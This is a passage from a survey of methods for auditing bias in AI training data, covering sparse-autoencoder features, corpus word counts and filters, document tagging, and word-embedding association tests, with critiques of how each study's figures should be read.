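The religion whose example texts mention crime most often is Islam in the three Gemma models and Hinduism in the other two. In Llama, even Buddhism is slightly ahead of Islam. Llama's result for Hinduism is hard to reconcile with the first half of the study, where Hinduism shares the fewest features with the violence sentences. An auditor could report that Llama's training data linked Hindus with violence least or most, depending on which measure they chose.

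The two measures can disagree because the second one describes the example texts, which depend on the collection they were drawn from. Suppose a model had a neutral feature that fired on every mention of a mosque. If the collection behind Neuronpedia's examples contained many reports of attacks on mosques, that feature's texts would score high for crime. Google hasn't published Gemma's training text, so nobody can say how closely the Pile resembles it in this respect. GPT-2 is a better case because OpenWebText was built to resemble its training text, but an auditor who trusts that resemblance could search OpenWebText for "Hindu" and "attack" without a dictionary.

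The choice of text collection may also explain the largest difference in the table. GPT-2's percentages are more than three times those of Gemma-2-2B for every religion, while within each model the highest percentage is less than twice the lowest. Simbeck and Mahran interpret GPT-2's figures as noisier and more exaggerated associations in a smaller model. But the text collections alone could produce the gap, since OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to, many of them news, and the Pile includes a lot of code and scientific writing. The Pile's percentages may also include matches unrelated to crime, because "radical" is a term in chemistry and "attack" is used in medicine and chess.

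Some of the leads are within sampling error. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, Islam is ahead of Christianity by 0.15 and 0.21 percentage points, about one standard error in each case, even if every text were an independent draw. The texts are far from independent, because a feature that fires on several sentences adds its examples each time. The lead in Gemma-2-9B-IT is much larger, at about one percentage point, or roughly 210 texts. Each returned feature seems to come with about 40 texts, so a single feature about terrorism, returned for five of the 13 Islamic words, would be enough to produce the whole difference. An auditor would learn more from the name of such a feature than from the percentage.

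The search words also don't separate perpetrators from victims. A report of a shooting at a synagogue raises Judaism's crime score just as a report of a crime by a Jewish suspect does. If a corpus covered antisemitic attacks thoroughly, that coverage would show up as an association between Jews and crime.

Simbeck and Mahran also searched the same texts for lists of places in seven regions. Europe and North America came up most for all five religions, and Africa, South America and Australia came up little. Asia came up more for Hinduism and Buddhism than for the other religions, and the Middle East came up more for Islam. In their abstract, they say these associations largely reflect where believers live, but in their discussion they attribute them to media visibility. The low count for Africa is evidence against the first explanation, since hundreds of millions of Christians and Muslims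 live there. The second is more plausible, but the study can't test it without counting the same places in randomly chosen texts. If Europe and North America also come up most in those texts, which is likely in English web text, the pattern has nothing to do with religion or the model.

The lists need some corrections. Egypt counts towards both Africa and the Middle East, Iran towards both Asia and the Middle East, and Georgia towards both Europe and Asia. A text about Atlanta could also trigger the entry for Georgia.

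A low score in either half of the study may also come from a lack of training data. *Entangled in Representations* (Yu, 2025) found that low-resource cultures are less susceptible to cultural bias in language models, probably because the models know little about them. Buddhism's low overlap with violence in most of the models could mean that the training text portrayed Buddhists kindly or that it seldom mentioned them, so count skew can hide association skew.

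### More text and fewer features

Languages are a useful comparison because an auditor can at least find out how much of each one the dictionary corpus contained. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* searched Llama 3.2 1B for features specific to one of 15 languages. The dictionaries, one for each of the model's 16 layers, had about two million features in total. The researchers ran 1,000 to 3,000 sentences in each language through the model and kept a feature if it met three conditions:

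1. It was active on more than 10 per cent of the tokens in at least one language.
2. It was active in at least 98 per cent of that language's sentences.
3. No other language activated it even half as often.

The researchers found 540 such features across 15 languages, an average of 36 per language. The dictionary corpus was a sample of RedPajama-v2 in which 74 per cent of the documents were English, 8 per cent German, 7 per cent Spanish, 7 per cent French and 4 per cent Italian. These five languages each had fewer features than any of the other ten, whereas an auditor who reasoned from features to text would expect English to have the most. German had 13 and Russian had 26, although Russian isn't among the languages listed for the sample. In tests on two Gemma 2 models, whose dictionaries come mainly from English text, English had the fewest features of all 15 languages.

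The paper's explanation is that abundant English text lets a dictionary learn narrower English features, which then fail the first condition. In an example with invented numbers, one Thai feature active on 40 per cent of Thai tokens would pass, while twenty English features active on 8 per cent of English tokens each would all fail, and English would appear to have no features of its own. The study found two English features in the last layer, one for conversation and one for formal prose, which fits this explanation.

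The third condition probably also contributes, because a feature that fires on both French and Italian isn't counted for either language. But similarity between related languages can't be the whole explanation, because Portuguese is as close to Spanish as any language in the study and still had more features than Spanish.

An experiment on the model supports the view that English is spread thinly over many features. The researchers suppressed each language's features and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. At the mildest setting, suppressing the Italian features raised perplexity by 65 on Italian and by less than 4 on every other language. Suppressing the few English features that passed the filter raised perplexity on English by only 0.8, so those features account for a small part of the model's English.

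A subject is more likely to get a feature when the corpus contains more text about it, but once the subject is common enough, feature splitting can leave only features too narrow to meet the auditor's threshold. In an audit of groups or regions, the count of broad features could therefore rise with coverage up to some point and then fall, so 13 features might indicate less text than 26, or much more. For the dictionary corpus, the study only counted documents in each language, and it didn't examine Llama's own training data.

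Some of the labels look like cultural findings. Two Korean features are labelled as concerning King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, a Portuguese one as concerning Brazil, and a Hindi one as concerning Pakistan. The Hindi label describes the examples that activated the feature most, and doesn't show that Hindi text in the training data dwells on Pakistan. The filter kept only features that were active in at least 98 per cent of one language's sentences, and Pakistan can't have come up in nearly all the Hindi ones, so the feature must respond to Hindi much more widely. Similarly, the strongest examples for one Turkish feature were verb endings in Romance languages. When a second model used the labels to predict where features fire, its precision was 0.85 but its recall only 0.64, as one would expect if the labels are narrower than the features.

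Uneven counts also cause errors when someone adds up features by group. The researchers built a language detector that scores each language by how often its features fire. It identified a German sentence about a Russian chess player, with her name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, as Russian. They suspect this was more likely because the detector had twice as many Russian features as German ones. An auditor who totals activations for "African" and "European" features would run the same risk with any text that mentions both.

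### Place names on a map

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, looked for geographic features without using labels. They gave Mistral-7B, an open French model, 20,343 place names: 9,959 in Italy, 6,294 in the UK and 4,090 in New York and three neighbouring states. Each prompt combined a place with its province, country or state, such as "Loughborough, England". They averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens, then trained a dictionary of 32,768 units on the averages from a middle layer.

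To test whether a feature follows the map, they used Moran's I, a standard measure of whether neighbouring places have similar values:

I = (N / Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ) · Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the feature's activation on place i, x̄ is its average over all N places, and wᵢⱼ is positive if places i and j are neighbours and zero otherwise. Values of I near 0 mean no spatial pattern, and values near 1 mean that neighbours have very similar activations. De Sabbata and colleagues counted a feature as spatial if its I was at least 0.3 and statistically significant.

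Of the about 154 features that were active on at least one place name, 67 passed the test, or more than two-fifths. By comparison, 15 per cent of the model's own neurons passed it across three layers. Geographic features therefore seem common among the active features, as they should be after training on nothing but place names. De Sabbata and colleagues divide the 67 by the size of the whole dictionary and take the result, 0.2 per cent, as a sign that the model represents geography in a sparse and diffuse way. That is the wrong denominator, because 99.53 per cent of the dictionary's units were zero on every place name.

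The dictionary's TopK rule allowed 2,048 active features per prompt, about thirteen times as many as ever fired, so by the end of training the limit meant to make it sparse had no effect. De Sabbata and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and suggest that such a large dictionary may be unnecessary for a small set of texts.

Several features are easy to recognise. One is high throughout Wales, another in southern Italy, and a third in large cities including London, Milan and New York. The Welsh feature is weak evidence of geographical knowledge, since every Welsh prompt contained the word "Wales" and the averaging mixed that word into each vector. The southern Italian feature is stronger evidence because the prompts named only the provinces, and the feature covers many of them. But neighbouring towns often have similar spellings, which could produce such a pattern even in a network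 with random weights, a control that De Sabbata and colleagues didn't run. Another feature is high around both Venice and Liverpool. The researchers considered whether a shared history as industrial ports explained this, but rejected the idea because Genoa, which has a similar history, scores low.

The study didn't examine Mistral's training data, and its inventory could not have supported a claim about that data because the prompts determined which regions could appear. De Sabbata and colleagues cite earlier work by Godey and colleagues, who trained linear probes to predict a place's coordinates from a model's activations. They found that the probes' accuracy correlates with the amount of geographical information in the training data. This links a model's representations to its training data, but the evidence comes from supervised probes, not an unsupervised list of features.

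### Encoders with different training sources

The location encoders that Betti and colleagues studied have an advantage over the language models above because the source of each encoder's training data is public. GeoCLIP was trained on Flickr photographs, which tend to show places that people visit. SatCLIP was trained on 100,000 satellite images spread fairly evenly over land, and Climplicit on maps of climate variables. Each dictionary had as many units as its encoder's vector had dimensions (256 to 1,024), and about 20 units were active per location.

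How well a dictionary fits is not a reliable clue to what a model learned from. If a dictionary fitted best when its corpus resembled the model's, auditors could try several corpora and infer the model's from the best fit. Dictionaries trained on evenly spread and human-visited locations provide a test of this idea. GeoCLIP's dictionary explained 65 per cent of the variance on visited places and 52 per cent on evenly spread ones, as the idea predicts. But SatCLIP and Climplicit, which learned from evenly spread data, also did better on visited places, with 99 per cent against 92 to 96 per cent. Visited places may be easier to reconstruct because so many of them are close together.

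A second method in the study describes each location as a combination of a few words from a fixed list of 2,000 geographical terms, instead of training a dictionary. For Paris, GeoCLIP's words were specific and detailed, while SatCLIP's were broader land-cover terms. For Siberia, GeoCLIP's top word was "tundra", but the others were general terms with no particular connection to geography. One would expect this difference between Paris and Siberia if an encoder represents a place in more detail when it appears more often in the training data, since people photograph Paris far more than Siberia.

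The evidence is limited. Betti and colleagues compared four regions using the top four words for each, and they don't report how many Flickr photographs came from either place. The encoders also used different text models. GeoCLIP could use an existing one, while SatCLIP needed one adapted to captions of satellite images, which are more likely to mention land cover than cafés. Some of the contrast between GeoCLIP and SatCLIP could come from these captions.

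The researchers also report that features helped them find faults in SatCLIP's training set. Several of the most visually consistent features led them to satellite images around Greenland with visible artefacts. This is a real discovery about the training data, which the researchers could confirm by looking at the images, but it doesn't show that an encoder had learned the artefacts. A feature that merely covers Greenland would bring up the same images, even in Climplicit, which was trained without satellite images.

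### Which findings concern the training data

The table sorts the main results by what they describe. The last column gives the evidence that each study has about the model corpus.

| Finding | What it describes | Evidence about the model corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Islam shares the most features with violence in five models (Simbeck and Mahran) | the models, if the lead survives a baseline | none |
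| Crime and region words in texts for each religion (Simbeck and Mahran) | the display texts | none for Gemma or Llama; a close imitation for GPT-2 |
| 26 Russian features and 13 German ones in Llama 3.2 1B | the model, its dictionary and the filter | none; document counts for the dictionary corpus only |
| Features for southern Italy and for large cities (De Sabbata and colleagues) | the model, within the regions prompted | none |
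| Satellite images with artefacts near Greenland (Betti and colleagues) | the display images, which are also SatCLIP's training images | direct inspection |
| More specific words for Paris than for Siberia in GeoCLIP (Betti and colleagues) | the model, and probably its training photographs | known source, no counts |

Only the last two rows support any claim about training data, and in both cases the researchers knew where that data came from. Anyone could look at the Greenland images directly, without inferring their content from the model. For Paris and Siberia, researchers could next count GeoCLIP's training photographs by region and check whether regions with more photographs get more specific words. They could do a similar check for the religion study using OLMo, whose training text is public. If the extra features for Islam appeared in OLMo too, they could count how often "mosque" occurs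 near "attack" in that text and compare it with "church" and "temple".

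## Audits of the corpus itself, by word counts and by feature tags

Anyone who has a model's training text can count how often "mosque" occurs near "attack" without training a dictionary, even when the corpus is very large. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built search and counting tools and ran them on ten public corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. These include the Pile and RedPajama, which researchers have also used to train and label dictionaries, and LAION-2B-en, a collection of over two billion web images with English captions.

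### Indexing and counting

The search tool uses an inverted index, which, like the index of a book, lists the documents that contain each word. To find the documents that mention both "Lagos" and "fraud", the program compares the two words' lists instead of rereading the corpus.

The counting tool reads the whole corpus by splitting it into pieces, counting each piece on a separate processor and adding up the results. Some counts, such as a tally of every ten-word sequence, would need too much memory, so the program turns each sequence into a short numerical code and counts the codes. Two sequences occasionally get the same code, which makes some of these counts too high. Elazar and colleagues ran the analyses on a single large machine with 224 processors.

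Duplicates make even an exact count hard to interpret. About half the documents in RedPajama and LAION-2B-en are copies of others, as are more than 60 per cent of those in the Pile, largely because its makers repeated some sources on purpose. A count that includes duplicates reflects a model's training data if it trained on every copy. But a thousand copies of one article about Lagos contain only one portrayal of the city, so an auditor should count mentions both with and without duplicates.

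### The C4 audit

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early audit of this kind. It examined C4, the corpus Google used to train its T5 models. C4 has 365 million documents and is a filtered copy of one month of Common Crawl, the public web archive from which most open corpora derive.

Dodge and colleagues estimated where the text came from by sampling 175,000 web addresses and looking up the country of the server behind each one. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3 per cent of the pages. India had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1 per cent, Pakistan 0.06 per cent and Nigeria 0.03 per cent, or about 27 pages, although each country has tens of millions of English speakers. Nigeria's small count matters less than the method's reliance on server location, which means that a Lagos newspaper renting space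 in a Virginia data centre counts as American.

Dodge and colleagues also looked for association skew. They gave a question-answering model built on T5 about 294,000 questions, each of which made it choose between people of two ethnicities. "Jewish" and "Arab" were among the most polarised of the 15 ethnicities, with the model favouring "Jewish". The researchers then counted positive and negative words in the C4 paragraphs that mention either term. Of the 3.4 million such words near "Jewish", 73.2 per cent were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent of the 1.2 million near "Arab". The gap was 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles, and there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles.

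This is direct evidence about the corpus, which no feature inventory of a released language model has provided. It is weaker evidence that the corpus caused the model's bias, and Dodge and colleagues don't claim that it did. They compared only one pair of ethnicities, and the direction of the gap would match the model's preference half the time by chance. Repeating the count for all 15 would have been a much better test. Words near "Arab" may also be negative because the paragraph reports a war, regardless of its author's view of Arabs.

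### What the filters remove

An auditor with the raw crawl can compare the text before and after each filtering step to find which one caused a gap. A model's features could show at most that the gap exists.

C4's makers deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, most of them sexual or offensive. Dodge and colleagues considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to infer authors' identities, so they used a model trained on tweets to estimate each document's dialect. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in white-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be deleted. When the researchers read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "gay" or "lesbian", they found that a fair number were neither offensive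 nor sexual.

After filtering, African American English made up 0.07 per cent of C4's documents. Its share before the blocklist, calculated from the removal rate, was only about 0.11 per cent, so something other than the blocklist must account for most of the scarcity. Earlier steps may have already removed such text, or a model trained on tweets may seldom recognise the dialect in longer and more formal writing.

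Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, found a better way to connect text with its writers. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, took the owner's location and occupation from it, and ran ten common filters on another page from the same site. One of the language detectors, which the makers of the Pile had used to select English text, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and on others the detector misclassified names of people, places and products as foreign text. All the pages had already passed a first check for English, so the full loss is probably larger.

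Filters for "quality" affected occupations more than regions. One such filter, a copy of the classifier used to filter GPT-3's training data, scores pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. Filtering by this score would favour writing by journalists over writing by home inspectors. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top tenth of pages, 38 per cent of the pages by news correspondents survived. When they removed only the bottom tenth, 33 per cent of the pages by home inspectors disappeared.

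### Countries in image captions

Two audits from 2026 counted countries in image captions. This is difficult because place names are ambiguous. "Buffalo" can be a city or an animal, and Cambridge is in both England and Massachusetts. To measure how much this matters, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, scored each labeling method by precision, the share of its country labels that are right, and recall, the share of the countries present that it finds.

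| Test captions or sentences | Matching against a list of place names | Language model with a place-name database |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 web captions, labelled by hand | precision 0.90, recall 0.28 | precision 0.91, recall 0.93 |
| 57,000 captions, each with a different town inserted | precision 0.24, recall 0.80 | precision 0.97, recall 0.91 |
| 1,665 sentences about cities in ten countries with low GDP | precision 0.13, recall 0.81 | precision 0.95, recall 0.91 |

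The last row is the most worrying for an audit of under-represented countries, because simple matching performs worst on those countries. The language model picks out the place names, looks up candidates in the database, and then uses the rest of the caption to choose a country.

Basu and colleagues studied English captions for 20 common subjects, such as houses and flags, in three large image collections. Of the images they could locate geographically, 48.0 per cent came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8 per cent from Africa and 1.8 per cent from South America. For Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4 per cent.

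A country's share correlated strongly with its GDP (0.82), so it matters whether shares are compared with population or with GDP. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, and its count ratio relative to population is about 0.2. But it produces only around 3 per cent of the world's output, so it is slightly over-represented relative to GDP. For a few of their subjects, Basu and colleagues avoided both references by comparing the captions with how common the objects are in each country. On average, they found about a third of countries under-represented.

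In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) applied fixed matching rules to five collections and found a similar correlation with GDP, 0.78 on average. The United States received between 10 and 21 per cent of the mentions they could assign. In a separate comparison, its share fell from 20.0 per cent in English captions to 8.5 per cent in a mixture of French, German, Spanish and Japanese captions. The ten largest economies still had more than half of the mentions in that mixture.

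Both audits covered two of the same collections, but Basu and colleagues found that three countries account for nearly half of the images, while Nayeem and Rafiei found that the top three account for at most 38 per cent of any collection. The difference could come from the matching method or from the restriction to 20 subjects, so a figure for the American share is hard to interpret without knowing both.

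Nayeem and Rafiei report what looks like an odd result for CC12M, a collection of 12 million captioned images. Iceland came first with 10.2 per cent of the mentions, just ahead of the United States. They treat this as a difference between sources, which a large batch of travel photographs could explain, but a matching error could also explain it. An auditor could settle the question by reading a hundred of the captions that matched Iceland. An auditor who found a surprising feature count for a closed model would have no comparable text to read.

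### Mentions, addresses and authors

A caption that mentions Kenya may come from an Ohio tourist's blog, so counting mentions doesn't show how much of the text Kenyans wrote. To find that out, an auditor needs some sign of where each page comes from.

Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) took this sign from web addresses in *FineWeb-CLaR*. They processed all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora from the company Hugging Face. Their program looks first for an explicit region setting in the address, then for a match in a table of 1.3 million known address patterns, and finally for a country ending such as ".ke". It assigned a region to 25.6 per cent of the documents.

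These region labels have no ground truth to check against, so Al Ghussin and colleagues compared them with the server's country and with the region declared in the page's code. Even the labels with the highest confidence matched the server's country only 22 per cent of the time and the declared region 41 per cent. They therefore warn against treating a region label as the author's location or culture.

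| Audit | Sign of location | What it locates |
|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues | the server's network address | the computer that hosts the page |
| Lucy and colleagues | places named on the "about" page | the site's owner, correctly for 79 per cent of the located sites in a manual check |
| Al Ghussin and colleagues | the web address | the country with which the address is associated |
| Basu and colleagues | places named in the caption | the subject of the picture |

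The region counts in FineWeb also show how an audit can miss a majority. British English was the largest combination of language and region, with 1.33 billion documents, ahead of American English. This is probably because British sites often have addresses ending in ".uk", while American ones mostly end in ".com", which does not indicate a country. An auditor who overlooked the three-quarters of documents without a label could conclude that the corpus was more British than American.

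Writers also leave majorities unmarked. An American newspaper writes "the Senate" and seldom "the American Senate", so a count of the word "American" misses much of its coverage of America. Gender counts similarly cover only people whose gender the text reveals. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), which has this limitation, labelled the gender of people in 15 occupations in data used to fine-tune the open model OLMo 3 and found that most of the occupations were predominantly male.

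Sampling can make a corpus appear to have gaps that it doesn't have. In an earlier version of their analysis, Al Ghussin and colleagues sampled about a fiftieth of the English text, and the entire Caribbean seemed to lack material on the cultural topics they tracked. That gap disappeared when they used the full corpus. Large counts can also mislead, because a third of the language and region combinations they studied got more than half of their documents from a single website. In a few cases, all the documents came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a source of machine-translated pages.

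These audits don't help with a corpus that its owner keeps private. Even a public corpus often only approximates the data used to train a well-known model. Elazar and colleagues point out that the corpus versions they analysed are not exactly the ones used to train GPT-2, the first Llama and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

### Tagging documents with features

Word counts work well for names but poorly for qualities that no particular word expresses, such as a condescending tone. Sparse autoencoders may be useful here in a different role, as tools for reading the corpus. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) pass documents through a "reader" model and record which features activate. The documents can come from anywhere, since the reader is not the model under study.

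Their reader was Llama 3.3 70B, with a dictionary of 65,536 units that the company Goodfire had trained on a million chatbot conversations. To compare two datasets, they proceed as follows:

1. Run every document through the reader and keep each feature's highest activation on any token.
2. Tag the document with every feature that activated at least once.
3. For each feature, calculate the share of documents with that tag in each dataset, and subtract one share from the other.
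4. Take the 200 features with the largest differences and have a language model write new labels for them from ten passages that activate the feature and ten that don't.
5. Have a language model merge these labels into at most ten hypotheses about how the datasets differ.
6. Have another language model judge whether each document really has the property, and recalculate the difference from its answers.

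The last step matters most for an audit, because it checks the hypothesis on the documents themselves and no longer depends on the feature.

Jiang and colleagues tested the comparison on film descriptions of different genres and on answers written in different tones. GPT-5 took the five features with the largest differences and compared them with the known answer, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related label and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. These are good scores, but both differences were deliberate and fairly obvious, and auditors would usually be looking for subtler ones.

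They also compared the method with language models that read pairs of documents directly and summarised or grouped the differences. On responses from recent chatbots, the hypotheses from features described larger verified differences on average. For example, Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. The language-model methods used two to eight times as many tokens. The saving is greatest with many datasets, because an auditor can tag each document once and reuse the tags in every comparison.

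### Tags that occur together

Tags can also reveal association skew. For two features with tag rates p(i) and p(j) that occur together in a share p(i, j) of documents, Jiang and colleagues calculate the normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 0 if two features are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. The method keeps pairs with a high NPMI whose labels have little in common, to avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

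As a test, the researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 texts from the Pile. The features recovered the combinations, while a language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on document order. In 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language appeared alongside features for race, gender and religion, and a language model confirmed most of these links. This is the closest the method has come to a demographic audit. However, the tags don't distinguish a comment that insults a group from one that quotes the insult to condemn it.

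Filtering for high NPMI also tends to miss stereotypes about small groups. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions Lagos, one in ten concerns crime, and the Lagos documents concern crime twice as often as average. The NPMI is only about 0.08. Even if every document about Lagos concerned crime, it would be 0.33, because most documents about crime would still be about other places. In one of their evaluations, Jiang and colleagues kept only pairs above 0.6, a threshold this association could never reach. It would be better to compare tag rates between documents that mention Lagos and documents that mention Chicago.

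### The Tulu-3 trigger phrase

The most convincing use of the method on training data concerns Tulu-3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. Jiang and colleagues tagged 10,000 examples from its fine-tuning data, treating prompts and responses separately. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts correlated with features for "hope" in the responses. They read the examples and found that many answers to mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model searching the same data for correlations had missed this one.

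They then wrote new prompts to find out what triggers the phrase. Tulu-3 had learned to use it, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes even for programming questions. Meta's own fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the training examples.

The case is persuasive because the researchers could check every link from the data to the model. They used the features to decide where to look, confirmed the pattern in the text, and showed with new prompts that the model had learned it. Once they knew the phrase, they could count it exactly with an ordinary text search. An association between a nationality and a crime would be harder to confirm, because it has no fixed wording and the model could have learned it from many other sources in its earlier training.

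### Natural and generated images in one dictionary

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) used a shared dictionary to compare real images with generated ones. The researchers took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, which includes LAION-2B-en. Four image generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) each produced a new image from every caption.

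All the images then went through DINOv2, an image-recognition model from Meta, and a dictionary of 32,000 features. The dictionary was of a type that builds each direction as a weighted average of real training examples, which makes it less sensitive to the random seed. For each feature k, the score is

δ(k) = σ(mean activation on generated images − mean activation on natural images),

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). A score of 0.5 means that the two averages are equal. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

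All four generators suppressed some concepts and exaggerated others, but tended towards suppression. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, while the exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. The scores of the two versions of Stable Diffusion had a correlation of 0.82, but those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of just 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. According to the study, all four generators were trained on LAION-5B, so the same source data can evidently lead to quite different gaps.

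Concepts that were rare in the natural images tended to deviate more. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, since a score below 0.1 requires the averages to differ by at least 2.2. If a concept occurs in one image in 1,000 with a strength of 20, its average is 0.02, and a generator that never produces it would score 0.495, which looks almost perfect. The researchers may have scaled the activations in a way the formula omits. For rare groups, comparing relative rates would work better than applying this rule.

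### What a shared dictionary cancels

Using the same dictionary for both datasets removes several of the problems that affect counts of features. The random seed, the dictionary's size and the labels are the same on both sides. A feature that misses some examples of its subject also does less harm. If it catches a share s of them, and the true rates in the two datasets are a and b, the ratio of the tag rates is

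(s · a) / (s · b) = a / b.

The sensitivity s cancels only when the auditor compares the same feature across two datasets, so it doesn't cancel when the auditor compares features for two countries within one dataset.

The cancellation also fails if s differs between the datasets. A feature for weddings might fire on them reliably in American English but often miss them in Nigerian Pidgin, or respond less to generated images than to photographs. Differences in document length can have the same effect. If a feature fires at random on one token in 1,000, it tags 18 per cent of documents with 200 tokens and 63 per cent of those with 1,000. The tag rates of two collections with identical content would then differ by a factor of 3.5, so an auditor should cut the documents to equal length before comparing them.

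A concept missing from the dictionary is a harder problem, because it produces no tags in either dataset and the comparison finds no difference. Rare subjects are the most likely to be missing, and a dictionary trained on chatbot conversations may have no feature for a Yoruba naming ceremony. Jiang and colleagues also found labels for only 61,521 of their 65,536 features, possibly because Goodfire had removed many features that it considered harmful. If so, the missing features may include those for slurs and hate speech, which a bias audit might need. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method similarly can't detect anything that DINOv2 and the dictionary represent poorly.

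### Data one holds and data one has never seen

An auditor who tags documents can check the tags against the text. If a crime feature fires on 30 per cent of the documents about Lagos, the auditor can read 50 of them to find out how many concern crime, and whether the people of Lagos appear as suspects, victims or police. The reader model's training affects the number of tagging errors, but not the text used to check for them.

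Auditors of a closed model don't have access to its training documents. If they find that a Lagos feature often activates together with a crime feature, they can't read those documents to check whether the training data is the reason.

If an auditor can't tag a closed model's training data, tagging a large amount of text generated by the model is a risky substitute, because the output may not be representative of that data. In the image study, the generators left out bird feeders and white space on documents, although LAION's images include both. Someone who had only the generated images would have concluded that the training data contained too few bird feeders and too many palm trees.

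## Embedding-association tests and the frequency effects they share with features

An auditor without the training text can still measure how closely a model associates a group's name with words for crime or success. Researchers did this with word embeddings years before sparse autoencoders. A word embedding gives each word a vector learned from the words that occur near it, so words used in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the best-known measurement of this kind, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). WEAT adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people pair two categories, by replacing reaction times with the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

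### The Word Embedding Association Test

The test needs two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. It first scores each target word w by its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B

It then compares the two target sets:

d = [mean s over X − mean s over Y] / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

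This effect size, d, is positive if the words in X are closer to A than the words in Y are. A permutation test divides the combined target words into two equal sets in every possible way. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a larger difference than the original division.

In this example with invented similarities, A contains words for crime and B words for business.

| Target word | Mean similarity to crime words | Mean similarity to business words | s |
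|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos (X) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Kano (X) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chicago (Y) | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Boston (Y) | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

The means are 0.15 for the Nigerian cities and −0.10 for the American ones, and the standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.16, so d is about 1.6. Four words are too few to rule out chance as the explanation for this apparently strong bias. There are only six ways to split them evenly between X and Y, and the real assignment gives the largest difference, which would happen by chance one time in six. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 assignments, enough for a meaningful test.

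The effect size d can't exceed 2. It measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how far apart they are. If every s in the table were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.6, so an auditor can't infer the size of a skew in the corpus from d.

Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made vectors, trained with the standard embedding method GloVe on 840 billion tokens of web text, and reproduced every human bias they tested. The effect size was 1.50 for associating pleasantness with flowers over insects, 1.41 for associating it with European American names over African American ones, and 1.81 for associating men's names with careers and women's with family.

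They also found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly an occupation's vector was associated with female words and the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States. The vectors therefore reflect employment statistics fairly accurately, but they are biased if the standard is gender parity.

### Word lists and sentences

The choice of words affects the result. For the same 16 pairs of names, the effect size was 1.50 with one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 with another. Caliskan and colleagues also left out some African American names because they were too rare in the corpus, then removed the same number of European American names at random to keep the sets equal in size. The test therefore does not measure associations for the names that appeared least often in the corpus.

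Someone also has to think of the bias before testing for it. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who might not think of caste and so miss a bias against certain Indian surnames. The paper proposes an algorithm that generates the tests from the vectors and a list of names. Crowdworkers confirmed that the biases it found in three public embeddings were largely consistent with human stereotypes.

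In newer language models, a word's vector depends on the sentence around it, so there is no single vector for "Lagos". *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes a version of WEAT that puts the target and attribute words into sentence templates. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) similarly compares the vectors of whole sentences. Templates make the words comparable, but the choice of template can affect the score.

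Cosine similarity is also less reliable in these models. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) cites evidence that contextual vectors are anisotropic, meaning they cluster in a narrow range of directions, so unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity. Some researchers therefore compare only the part of each vector that lies along a chosen dimension of meaning.

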